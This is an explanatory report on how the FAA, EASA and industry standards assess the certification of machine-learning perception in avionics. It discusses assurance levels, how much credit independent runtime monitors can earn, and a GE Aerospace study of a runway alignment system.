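The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, starts from existing regulations, which require equipment to perform its intended function and keep the effects of failures acceptable. The FAA expects these rules to be adequate for frozen networks, but acknowledges that the guidance on software and hardware is not. It agrees with each applicant on the evidence needed, using project-specific "issue papers", and wants companies to gain experience with less critical functions first. It plans to base general policy on these projects. It planned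 to publish position papers on particular uses in early 2026, and advisory circulars at an unspecified date. The FAA thought it might be possible to agree with other authorities on methods for highly critical networks in three to five years.

Developers in Europe can read in advance that EASA will expect monitoring of inputs, outputs and confidence, whereas developers in the United States have to find out what the FAA expects during the project. The FAA's approach should produce criteria that fit real equipment, but it leaves early applicants with more uncertainty. Both agencies expect developers to watch for changed conditions once a system is in service. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA predicts when AI will arrive, with fully autonomous airliners around 2050, while the FAA does not.

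The agencies also disagree about the network's role in the cockpit. EASA writes of "human-AI teaming" and extends crew resource management, the training that helps pilots work together, to include AI. The FAA rejects this approach and treats AI as a tool. It argues that when automation takes over a pilot's task, responsibility passes to the designer, and that calling the software a teammate obscures this.

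Neither agency's document cites an approved airborne system that uses learned perception. EASA's closest examples are Daedalean's visual landing guidance and Boeing's automatic taxiing system. Both come from joint studies in which the partners tried some of the objectives. The FAA mentions avionics projects under review but does not name them. Its example of machine learning in an existing standard is ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that does not interpret camera images.

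### How much credit can a monitor earn?

If a wrong position causes a crash only when the network makes an error and an independent monitor misses it, ARP4754A lets designers develop one of the two to level A and the other to a level as low as C. Level C is also the limit in the draft ED-324. A level C network with a level A monitor is therefore a possible route to approval for landing, even though a network alone is not.

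Regulators and standards differ on how far this reasoning extends. ASTM F3269 goes furthest, since it accepts an unassured network if it is paired with an assured monitor and fallback. EASA is more cautious and lets a protective layer make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. The FAA treats the matter as a research question, asking how anyone can be confident in the backup and why a backup that guarantees safety is not the primary system.

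The FAA's question about the backup has a good answer for taxiing, because braking is safe but does not get the aircraft to the gate. The question is harder to answer for landing. If the fallback is a radio landing system, the aircraft could have used it from the start. At an airport without one, the fallback is a go-around, which does not land the aircraft.

An assurance level also describes how rigorously engineers develop a component, not how often it is wrong, so the combined error rate of the network and monitor must separately meet the safety target. If the network gives a dangerously wrong position once in 100,000 flight hours, about the usual limit for a major failure, the monitor may miss at most one such error in 10,000, or 0.01%, to meet the one-in-a-billion target. In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, all three monitors together missed about 52% of the wrong outputs on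 undegraded images. Many of those errors would not have been dangerous, but 52% is far above 0.01%. Developing such a monitor to level A would ensure that the software applied its limits correctly, but the monitor would still miss about half of the errors.

#### What independence requires

EASA says that the safety requirements for the protective layer "may" include independence from the network, but it doesn't define how much is enough. Giving the layer separate code and a separate processor prevents one software fault from disabling both it and the network, but fog or another outside cause can still defeat both at once. A monitor that uses the network's own confidence score is especially vulnerable to such shared failures, so meeting EXP-07 should earn little credit for independence. A monitor may share the network's camera to detect a dirty lens, but developers then have to test it on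 the kinds of dirt that mislead the network.

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), an FAA-sponsored study led by GE Aerospace, analyses a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft aligned with the runway after touchdown. The system has three cameras, each with its own network and a filter that blocks unfamiliar images. The safety argument uses the Overarching Properties, which the FAA is exploring with NASA as an alternative to the usual standards. These require a developer to show that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the system implements it correctly, and that anything else the system does is harmless.

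The hazard assessment classifies both wrong steering guidance and the loss of guidance from all three channels as catastrophic. When a filter blocks an image, its network gives no output, so fog over the runway could make all three filters block at once and leave the aircraft without guidance. A monitor can therefore receive credit only for protecting against misleading outputs. Credit for protecting against loss of guidance has to come from a fallback that still works in fog.

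The filters would not necessarily help at night either. The network in the study was trained on simulator images of morning, afternoon, overcast and night conditions. Its squared error was 15.7 on night images, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the other conditions. Because the training data included night images, a filter for unfamiliar images might not block them. If all three channels used this network, they would all become less accurate at night.

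The case for lowering a network's assurance level because it is monitored is strongest when a simple monitor compares the network's output with that of an assured sensor that does not depend on light or weather, and a proven fallback is available. A statistical check on the camera image may still be worth having, but its measured miss rates are too high to justify lowering the network's assurance level.
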